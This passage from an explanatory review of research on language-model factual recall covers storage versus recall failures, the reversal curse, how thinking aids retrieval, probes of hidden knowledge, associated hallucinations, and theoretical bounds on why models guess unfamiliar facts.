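Gemini 3 Pro stores 98 percent of the facts, and GPT-5 stores 95 percent. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26 percent of the facts despite storing them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 34 percent. Thinking reduces these shares to 11 and 12 percent. Of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro gets wrong both with and without thinking, about seven in eight are stored but not recalled. For Gemma3 1B, the share is about one in eight.

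The last two such figures slightly overstate performance, because the profiles credit a model with a fact if the model passes in either mode. Thinking also makes some models fail on facts they otherwise get right.

In the Gemma3 family of open models, encoding failures fall from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion, while recall failures rise from 13 to 32 percent. Calderon and colleagues infer that scaling increases what these models store without necessarily improving what they can access. But a model can only fail to recall facts it stores, and the larger models store far more. As a share of stored facts, direct recall rises from 6 percent in the smallest model to 24, 37 and 47 percent in the next three, and reaches 74 percent in Gemini 3 Pro. Recall therefore also improves a lot with scale, but it lags behind storage, so most of the remaining failures are recall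 failures.

### Rare facts

Language models do badly on obscure facts, and researchers have usually blamed limited capacity, reasoning that the model saw the fact too rarely to learn it. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stores 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it stores, it directly recalls 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap is substantially larger than the storage gap in all thirteen models except the three smallest Gemma3 models.

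Gemini 3 Pro is eleven times as likely to lack a rare fact as a popular one (5.5 against 0.5 percent), though the gap is only five percentage points because it stores nearly all facts of both kinds. Once stored, a rare fact is only 2.4 times as likely as a popular one to fail direct recall. Rarity therefore still affects learning. Even so, most of the model's errors on rare facts are recall failures, since out of 100 rare facts it lacks five or six and stores but can't directly recall about 35.

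"Rare" is also relative. These facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, and page visits are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears elsewhere. A fact from a local newspaper or a company's internal documents could be much rarer.

### The reversal curse

In 2024, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B", when given B, often can't supply A. They called this the reversal curse. A natural explanation is that the model learns the link in only one direction.

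Twelve of the thirteen models in the WikiProfile study recall fewer facts when the question is reversed. GPT-5 recalls 82.9 percent on direct questions and 74 percent on reverse ones. In the larger models, 40 to 50 percent of the facts that are not known fail only on the reverse questions. But this disadvantage disappears when the model only has to pick the right answer from four options. Nine models then do better on the reverse version than on the direct one, and the other four do about equally well on both. In an August 2026 summary, Calderon and colleagues state that the reversal curse "is a recall problem".

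The multiple-choice result supports this, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the link in both directions. When asked "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" and given four options, a model can check where each band first played. This uses only the link from band to club, because the options include the name the model couldn't produce on its own.

Some reverse questions also contain extra clues. One of the study's direct questions is at which event the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered. The answer is the 18th Rome Film Festival, but many films could have premiered there, so the reverse question has to specify that the film was "directed by Paola Cortellesi". A model that knew only who directed the film could choose correctly from a list. It might also just match the options to the question, as in Xia and colleagues' decoy test. The result still establishes that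 failing a reverse question is poor evidence that a model lacks the fact.

Wording, unlike direction, made little difference to the overall success rate. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing this rate for wording close to the article and for everyday wording, and found no significant effect. However, a model could succeed on somewhat different facts in each wording and still have the same overall rate.

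### Does thinking retrieve a fact or derive it?

Thinking helps with arithmetic because each step builds on the last, but it is less clear why it should help a model remember where a band first played. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make responses more varied, so that one of them is right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. For example, the model could guess that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk because the band formed in Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that hosted new bands. Or thinking might help the model retrieve a fact that it already stores.

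More variety could turn zero correct responses out of eight into two, but not into seven. In models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking increases the share of questions answered correctly nearly every time, which rules out variety as the main explanation. The researchers also prompted Gemma3 models, which have no such training, to reason step by step. In the 4B, 12B and 27B versions, this produced more questions with at least one correct response but fewer with consistently correct ones. Asking a model to think may therefore do little for recall unless its developer has trained it to.

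To separate retrieval from inference, the researchers compared stored and unstored facts. Among facts that the thinking-trained models did not know directly, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored ones and less than 20 percent of the unstored ones. Retrieval should produce this difference because it can only work on stored facts.

Inference could produce some of the same pattern, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Another complication is that many stored facts only just fail the four-question test, like the Oasis fact with its single grade of 0.5, so a small improvement is enough for them to pass. Facts that are not stored probably start much further from the threshold. The comparison group is also small in the strongest models. For Gemini 3 Pro, only about 40 facts are not stored. Retrieval remains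 the simplest explanation for questions this direct, but the study doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from it.

### What the thinking contributes

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined what happens while a model is thinking. They used three models whose thinking can be switched on and off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B), so the stored knowledge is the same in both modes. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 of the four kinds used in the study of hidden knowledge (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors).

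The measure is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, for $k$ up to 100. Thinking kept its advantage at every $k$ for every model and both sets of questions, and the advantage often grew with $k$. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@$k$ at some values of $k$. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, a model without thinking should have caught up after enough attempts. The gains were not larger on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, although there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

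One possible explanation is extra computation, since each token the model writes gives it another pass through its layers before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other set. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so being in thinking mode doesn't account for the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell.

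For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without thinking first. It gave the correct year, 2018, after thinking that contained no useful information or after filler text of similar length, but it answered incorrectly after only one short sentence of filler.

Filler never matched real thinking, so the researchers also tested the content. They extracted the facts that the model had written while thinking, removed any that stated the answer to the question, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of the same length, and they recovered most of the gain in pass@$k$ from thinking. The researchers call this effect factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the wanted one easier to retrieve. Removing every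 fact that mentioned the answer at all reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it.

Their example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model answered "Jitari Malla". While thinking, it listed all ten kings. When the researchers deleted the statement naming the tenth and supplied the other facts, the model correctly answered Birendra. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. This is consistent with priming, but a list of nine kings also rules out nine wrong answers and shows where the next one belongs, so retrieval and inference are hard to tell apart.

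A model's thinking can also mislead it when it includes false facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each fact in 100 thinking texts per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of the texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4 percent of those with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained among texts for the same question. Keeping only the texts with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on the other set. However, this filtering requires a search tool, and a system with one could look up the answer directly.

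Training may improve recall with fewer resources. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that models trained to reason do not by default reason in the way that best helps recall. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can teach these models to access their stored knowledge better.

### Could the article give the answer away?

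The claim that the strongest models store 95 to 98 percent of the facts depends on the two storage tasks, which both give the model about 100 words of the source article. A capable model that never learned where Oasis first played might still guess the Boardwalk from a passage about Manchester bands in the early 1990s. Each such guess would make a fact the model never stored look like one it stored but failed to recall.

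To guard against guessing, Calderon and colleagues selected answers that the preceding text doesn't make obvious, and they kept thinking off. Gemma3 1B, given the same passages, passed the storage test for only 14 percent of the facts, so the answers can't simply be copied from the text. But this is weak evidence about GPT-5, which has far more background knowledge to guess with. The stricter threshold doesn't rule out guessing either, since a model can make the same correct guess eight times. A better check would use articles about events after a model's training data ends. The model can't have learned those facts, so its success rate would show how often guessing works.

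The tests can also miss facts that a model has stored. With thinking, GPT-5-mini answered questions about 3.2 percent of the facts correctly even though it failed both storage tasks for them, and it may have stored some of these facts.

Newer models have since replaced all thirteen, and extrapolating from the trend would be risky. GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-5 but stores fewer of the facts (92 percent against 95) and directly recalls fewer.

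### Newer tests of recall

More recent studies test other models in other ways, and their results depend on what they count as recall. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses 1,094 questions about obscure facts with several documented accounts. The three strongest models gave no verified answer in only 2.2 to 2.7 percent of cases. But in 45 to 47 percent they gave only part of what the sources document, and more thinking did not consistently make the answers complete. As with WikiProfile, recall looks nearly perfect if one success is enough, but much weaker if the model has to get everything.

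*Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) gives less support to the view that most errors are failures of recall. When models failed to recall something, they could recognise the right answer in 37.8 percent of cases. In the other 62.2 percent they failed at recognition too, so there was no sign that the fact was stored. The model may still have held it, since the recognition test doesn't present the fact in its original context.

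Sok, Yeom and colleagues' *On the Tip of the Tongue: First-Token Cueing as a Behavioral Probe* (2026), which shares its main title with Ruscio and Thompson's paper, tests 16 open models on questions they get wrong. The researchers supply the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrects between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

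A hint also gives the model information, so a model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. To account for this, Sok and colleagues took questions where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely candidates. They compared how confidently the model continued from that token and from a wrong one that was about as probable and began an answer of the same type. The four models they tested were more confident after the correct token in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This is evidence of stored knowledge beyond the hint, but the margin is modest, so the share of errors that a hint corrects overstates how many are recall failures.

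Sok and colleagues also report that sampling 16 responses with thinking solves 77 percent of the errors that the hint corrects in Llama 3.1 8B, and 62 percent in the 70B version. They treat one correct answer in 16 as evidence that a fact is stored, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues' storage test excludes thinking and requires a majority of responses to be correct. Under the looser criterion, more lucky guesses count as evidence of storage.

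### Hidden knowledge as recall that depends on context

Calderon and colleagues suggest a different reading of the evidence from probes. A fact that seems to be detectable only in a model's internals may be one that the model can state in some contexts but not in others. On this view, Gemma failed to produce "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples because the one short question it was given was a poor cue. It might have written the name easily if given the opening of an article about the Volvo B58.

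*Thinking to Recall* offers some support. It includes the same four kinds of question as the study of hidden knowledge, and one of the same models, Qwen3-32B. With thinking on, more questions had at least one correct answer among 100 samples, so the model can produce some answers that repeated sampling without thinking misses if it writes something first. But no one has yet tested the same facts with both a probe and continuation of the source text. Calderon and colleagues took no internal readings, and the study of hidden knowledge gave the models no articles to continue. A direct test would take the correct answers that a probe ranks first but the model never produces, and count how many the model gives when it continues the source text.

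## The case that internal readings show something other than a hidden answer

Sceptics accept the probe scores but doubt that they reveal hidden answers. Some argue that the model's output already contains the same information, but a badly placed threshold or a poor prompt obscures it. Others argue that a probe detects whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which can happen even when the answer is false. Evidence also suggests that some probes pick up features of the question that any other model could detect equally well.

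### A verdict on the wrong side of the cut-off

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, to check 1,200 conclusions against a set of premises. Half followed from the premises. The others each differed from a valid conclusion by one edit that changed the meaning, such as a negation or a swap of two roles.

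The model answered YES every time, so it was right on exactly half. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for logical structures it had not seen in training. On those two numbers alone, the model appears to hold the right verdict but not give it.

The researchers then looked at the logits of the two possible answers. Let

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

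The model answers YES whenever $m$ is above 0. Here $m$ was above 0 in all 1,200 cases, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89. Most of what the probe found was therefore in the output too. In this invented example, each Y is the value of $m$ for a valid conclusion and each N the value for an invalid one:

```
                   N   N  Y N     Y    Y
0---------1---------2---------3---------4
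^                             ^
model's cut-off               fitted cut-off
```

With the cut-off at 0, the model answers YES all six times and is right three times. Moving the cut-off to 3 makes it right five times but doesn't change the order of the six values. The valid conclusion has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89 wherever the cut-off lies.

Villuri and colleagues fitted one number, the cut-off, on 29 of their 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Setting the cut-off at the median of $m$ also gave 81 percent, and this requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid but needs no labelled answers. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, moving the average of $m$ from 4.6 standard deviations above 0 to almost exactly 0 while barely changing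 the AUC.

The offset also explains much of why small changes to a prompt affect accuracy. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average of $m$ moved away from 0. A cut-off fitted to one wording works less well on others, so a developer has to refit it for each prompt. When the answer labels were arbitrary letters, with "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, the 4-billion-parameter model could rank nearly every pair backwards, which no cut-off could repair.

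### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Probe | Output logits | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | rank well | rank well | a better cut-off |
| Concealed | rank well | rank worse than the probe | access to hidden states |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | more capability or knowledge |

They call the last regime "undetected", since another kind of probe might still find something. A model can also be in two regimes at once. Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, but even with the fitted cut-off it reached only 81 percent, compared with 90 percent for the probe. That remaining difference is the concealed part, and it shrinks in larger models:

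| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of output logits | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers are worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

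The drop from 0.076 to 0.008 overstates how much the probe's advantage shrinks, because the logits already score 0.98 at 8B, which leaves little room for improvement. At 0.6B, the logits put 11.3 percent of pairs in the wrong order and the probe 3.6 percent, so the probe makes about two thirds fewer ranking errors. At 8B, the figures are 2.0 and 1.1 percent, a reduction of a little under half.

In practice, though, the probe improves only slightly on the 4B model's own verdicts. It was right about 52 of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged. But its overall accuracy was only 95.0 percent, against the model's 93.2, so it must have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model got right.

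Some of the probe's score also came from the conclusions alone. A probe on states from runs without the premises still reached 0.82, because an edited sentence is often less plausible than the original. When the edit swapped two roles and kept the same words, that probe reached only 0.59. The full probe reached 0.92 on those edits, so it was detecting a real judgement about the premises.

To check that their method doesn't find hidden verdicts everywhere, the researchers had Qwen3-0.6B verify answers about mazes designed so that wrong answers contain no such clues. The model again answered YES to everything. On mazes of four to six steps, the logits reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost nothing to find. On mazes of two or three steps, the logits reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

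That last gap, about 0.12, is larger than any in the logic task. It appeared where the model could do only part of the task, and a model asked about an obscure fact may be in a similar position. The tiny gaps at 4B and 8B come from a task those models had nearly mastered, so they are weak evidence about harder questions.

### A probe's advantage depends on what it is compared with

A probe can seem to reveal hidden knowledge because researchers compared it with a poor way of reading the model's output. Liu, Casper and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). They found that probes often outperformed a model's output because the probes were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they gave more confident, correct ones.

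The two versions of a paper by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, illustrate how much this matters. Both versions use 50 questions with known answers to calculate a direction in the hidden states, the average state for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones:

$$\delta = \bar h_{\text{correct}} - \bar h_{\text{incorrect}}$$

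The method then scores a new answer by how far its hidden state points along $\delta$. This works about as well as a trained linear probe.

The earlier version tested five models and compared the direction with the length-corrected probability of each answer's text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using the direction raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 48 to 80 percent. The researchers concluded that hidden states contain information about correctness that the model discards when it generates text.

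The current version, subtitled "Mostly Not", tests 12 models and adds a stronger comparison, in which the model answers by choosing a lettered option. The direction scores 3.4 to 26.0 points below this new comparison in all 36 combinations of a model and a knowledge benchmark, though it still beats the old comparison in 34 of them. The information that seemed hidden was available in the output once the researchers asked for it in a suitable format.

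The new comparison gives the output one advantage, because lettered options let the model compare all the answers at once, while the direction scores them one at a time. The small number of calibration questions explains little of the difference, because the direction was still 8.2 to 12.8 points behind the output with 200 questions instead of 50.

Software can also make an output score look worse than it is. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines lm-polygraph, a library for measuring how uncertain a model is. Its default version of P(True) reads the probability of the word "True" at a point where the model is about to write something else. On 500 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, Qwen3-14B's most probable token at that point was always an option letter. For Qwen3-4B, the resulting score had an AUC of 0.42 on MMLU and 0.19 on trivia questions, both worse than guessing,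 so almost any probe would beat it.

### Does this explain the gap on open questions?

A misplaced cut-off can't explain the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their measure $K$ depends only on how a score orders the answers to one question, so it doesn't change if a bias towards "yes" raises the yes-minus-no margin equally for every answer. The probe also did better than P(True), which plays much the same role as the YES and NO logits in the logic task. In the terms of Villuri and colleagues, this gap is concealed rather than miscalibrated.

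A better output score might still narrow the gap between internal and output scores. Gekhman and colleagues had the model judge each answer separately and did not try showing it all the candidates together. Kadavath and colleagues had found that showing a model several sampled answers improved its judgements, and the lettered format strongly affected Armstrong and colleagues' results. Running the same comparison with a list of candidates would directly test whether the gap narrows.

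Even if the output did as well as the probe, the model would not necessarily answer open questions better. In the logic task, the correct answer is always one of two tokens, and moving the cut-off is enough to switch between them, but a model asked who makes the Volvo B58 has to choose among thousands of names. If "Volvo Buses" has a probability near zero, no cut-off between YES and NO will make the model write it. The developer first has to find the name and offer it as a candidate.

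Evidence also suggests that expression can fail in other ways. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a model's hidden states for the same input under different instructions for giving its judgement. The differences were concentrated in a few dimensions, which they call the expression subspace. They then removed those dimensions' contribution from a linear predictor of the judgement.

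On negated questions, the original predictor's AUC was 0.504 for whether one statement follows from another and 0.480 for whether a response is safe. After the removal, the scores were 0.825 and 0.891. Moving a cut-off could not have produced that improvement, because an AUC near 0.5 means the ranking is uninformative. The judgement also remained readable under new instructions that made the model's final answers less reliable. So a model can form a judgement that its answer doesn't reflect. However, these tasks also give the model something to judge and don't require it to recall a name.

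### Clues in the written answer

When a model writes a longer answer, the text alone may show that the answer is wrong. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which two other language models marked. A simple classifier using ten visible features, including length, format and completeness, scored 0.95 for the 4B model under strict marking, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the hidden states. Most failures were fragments or half-finished conclusions, so the classifier could recognise most errors without access to the model's internals.

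The marking method can create a similar problem. Keyword marking partly measures the wording of an answer, so a probe can do well by detecting wording. When the researchers marked answers by keyword, the visible features scored 0.87 and the probe 0.86. The stricter marking cut the share of conclusions marked correct from 15.7 to 5.5 percent and changed which predictors worked.

These results show that an experiment on written answers needs a comparison with the visible text before it can support a claim about hidden information, though the hidden states may still contain more than the text does. Short factual answers are less prone to this problem because answers such as "Oasis" and "Blur" look equally complete.

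*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes such a comparison on a model that reuses the same layers several times. The task is to predict whether a response's eventual answer will be correct, using only responses that have not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens. Visible features scored 0.515, close to guessing. A classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and those 48 tokens scored 0.641, and a probe on the hidden states scored 0.758. These figures are imprecise because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

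The probe therefore detected more than the simple features captured. But a language model fine-tuned on the text was a stronger baseline, and across questions the hidden states did not outperform every method that used the visible text. A signal remained when the study compared two answers to the same question, which matters most for choosing an answer.

### Recall is not the same as truth

The name "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago", where Obama's political career began. A model that relies on this association may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" only because it is a plausible city.

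Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the Obama and Johnston errors arise in different ways. The Obama error uses the same internal process as a correct answer, since the model retrieves something it learned about the subject. They call this an associated hallucination and the Johnston error an unassociated one. If they are right, a probe may detect whether the model is retrieving something, which would help catch the Johnston error but not the Obama error.

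They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To sort the errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after blocking, and $M$ is their average, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}$$

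It is 0 if blocking has no effect, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. An error counts as associated if its divergence is greater than the average for correct answers. These are the results for Llama:

| Type of answer | Number | AUC of existing detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | |
| Associated hallucination | 1,406 | 0.48–0.69 |
| Unassociated hallucination | 7,381 | 0.86–0.93 |

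So detectors that catch unassociated errors well are little better than guessing on many associated ones. Similarly, when the model was trained to refuse, it learned to do so in 82 percent of cases with unassociated errors but only 33 percent of cases with associated ones.

A good overall score can hide this weakness, because the AUC over all errors is the average of the two AUCs weighted by the number of errors of each type. About 16 percent of Llama's errors are associated. A detector that scores 0.60 on those and 0.90 on the rest has an overall AUC of

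$$0.16 \times 0.60 + 0.84 \times 0.90 \approx 0.85$$

The best trivia probe in the study by Orgad and colleagues got the same score. They did not sort errors in this way, so their probe could mostly be detecting when the model has nothing to recall. That explanation would also fit their finding that errors a model repeats consistently are hard to predict.

Associated errors are more common on well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, Llama's answers were 5 percent correct, 1 percent associated errors and 94 percent unassociated errors. Among those with the most views, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 percent, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. Since people ask more often about well-known subjects, associated errors may be more common in everyday use than in the full test.

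### How far does the association argument reach?

Cheang and colleagues partly guaranteed their result by defining associated errors as those that depend strongly on attention to the subject, which makes them resemble correct answers in that respect. They acknowledge this and point to other measurements. Corrupting the hidden states at the subject's name, or at the last token, also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors. The hidden states at the subject's name had about the same magnitude for both, while for unassociated errors the magnitude was around 5 percent smaller in the middle layers.

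The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. It is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and the test would have classified those as unassociated if they had been wrong. The two types of error are better understood as ends of a scale than as separate kinds.

In the refusal experiment, the researchers trained the model directly on associated errors, and it still refused only a third of the time. This weakens another possible objection, that ordinary detectors do badly on associated errors because most of the errors in their training data are unassociated.

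The study of hidden knowledge is harder to explain this way. The Volvo B58 shares its name with a BMW engine, so "BMW" is the kind of answer an association would produce. A probe that measured only association strength should have ranked "BMW" highly, but the study's probe ranked it below both correct answers. This is one example, but the probe's advantage also held on average across the study, where the model itself generated the wrong answers. Researchers could settle the matter by sorting those wrong answers with the attention test and checking whether the probe still ranks the ones produced by association below the correct answers.

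Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, also suggest that hidden states contain more than recall. Armstrong and colleagues found that, unlike on the knowledge benchmarks, their direction beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Models have had plenty of chances to learn these misconceptions, so by Cheang and colleagues' argument the resulting errors should be hard to detect.

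However, a version of the direction based on the answers alone kept 96 percent of the accuracy. Many false answers on TruthfulQA are complete false statements, so a reader can reject them without knowing the question. The answer-only direction also worked on separate true/false statements without further adjustment, which suggests that it responds to truth and not just to the style of the answers. It had little in common with the directions from the knowledge benchmarks, and its advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, because the outputs of larger models improve enough to match it. Like the probe in the study of hidden knowledge, it shows that a model can recognize an answer already in the input, not that it can retrieve one.

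The choice of false statements also matters in older studies of truth in hidden states. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* criticises these studies for using unrealistic synthetic statements, which limits what they show about text a model writes itself. If researchers make a false statement by swapping in a random city, the model probably doesn't associate the subject with that city, so the statement resembles the errors that are easiest to detect. A model's own mistakes are usually more plausible to it. The paper therefore introduces a way to sample plausible false statements and a more difficult dataset.

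### Could another model's hidden states do as well?

People can often tell whether they know something before they say it, using information that no observer has. If a probe on a model's hidden states detects similar private knowledge, it should predict that model's errors better than a probe on another model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

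The researchers gave each model the same questions and trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a particular model would answer correctly. For example, one probe predicted Gemma's success from Gemma's own hidden states, and others predicted it from Llama's or Qwen's. The data covered three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

On the full test sets, probes trained on a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over probes trained on other models. On trivia, Gemma's own probe scored 0.018 higher in AUC than the best outside probe, Llama's scored the same, and Qwen's scored 0.010 lower. Much of the signal must therefore come from information available to all the models, such as how obscure the subject is. When the researchers reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their accuracy on factual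 questions.

But this comparison could miss private knowledge. Two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, so a probe on Llama can predict Gemma's errors fairly well by predicting Llama's. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, about a fifth of the data.

On these, a model's own probe did have an advantage for facts. Averaged over layers, the advantage was typically 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC, or about 5 percent of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. At the best layer it was often larger, up to 0.081. It was absent in the early layers and grew from roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model, which fits the idea that it reflects the retrieval of facts. There was no such advantage in mathematics, and on one set of school-level problems the outside probes usually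 did better. Much the same things may make a mathematics problem hard for every model, while each model has learned a somewhat different set of facts.

Even for facts, the private signal is weak. The reported gains imply that a model's own probes had AUCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the questions where models disagree. A user could not rely on such a probe to decide which of two models to believe. The scores are low partly because the questions were selected for disagreement, and on these questions a general sense of difficulty doesn't help and may mislead.

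This is strong evidence that a probe's success doesn't prove a model has special insight into its own errors, but it is much weaker evidence against hidden answers. Ashuach and colleagues' probes read only the question, while Gekhman and colleagues' probe compares different answers to the same question, so a sense of the question's difficulty wouldn't help it. A model can also hold a hidden answer that other models hold too. If Llama's hidden states ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" as reliably as Gemma's did, the most likely explanation would be that both models had learned who makes the bus, even though Gemma answered "BMW".

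## The case that the knowledge is missing and the model guesses

The fourth position is that in many hallucinations the model holds no correct answer, because it never learned the fact and guessed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A model that had learned one wrong date would probably have repeated it, so three different dates look like guesses.

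According to the paper, such answers arise because training on text produces a model that guesses, and the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

### Why a model invents birthdays

A model that has seen enough sums can work out a new one because sums follow rules, but no rule connects a person's name to their birthday. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the model has no basis for preferring the right date to the other 364. A probe couldn't find the right date in the hidden states either, because training never put that information into the parameters.

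Kalai and Vempala estimate how common this is by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a fifth of all birthday statements in the text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If you remove one statement at random, there is a one-in-five chance that the remaining text doesn't contain that birthday. The chance is nearly the same for a new statement, such as one in tomorrow's obituaries, so about a fifth of new birthday statements should give birthdays that aren't in the training text.

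After its main training run, a model imitates the text it learned from. It therefore states birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the text does, in a fifth of its birthday statements, and gets the date wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate is

$$0.20 \times \frac{364}{365} \approx 0.199$$

or about 20 percent. The facts seen once matter here only as a way to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. The argument doesn't imply that a model forgets what it read once.

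### The bound

Kalai and Vempala proved their result for a model that writes text without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions, and to models that can answer "I don't know". With at least 99 percent probability, a model trained on $N$ examples by any method has an error rate of

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by $N$. $|E|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, 364 for birthdays, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With sr at 0.20 and $\delta$ at 0, the bound depends on the amount of data:

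| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (the bound is below 0) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-calibrated model can get close to this limit, so nobody can prove a much higher one.

The earlier version is of little use for birthdays. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, instead of $2/|E|$. For birthdays that is 300/364, or about 0.82, which cancels the whole estimate unless more than 82% of birthdays appear only once. The earlier version works for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of such posts appear only once. About half of what a calibrated model writes about people's lunches would then be false.

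The term $\delta$ compares how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ with how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Standard training keeps the two frequencies close. If the model gave such answers too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities would reduce the training loss, so training would tend to make that change.

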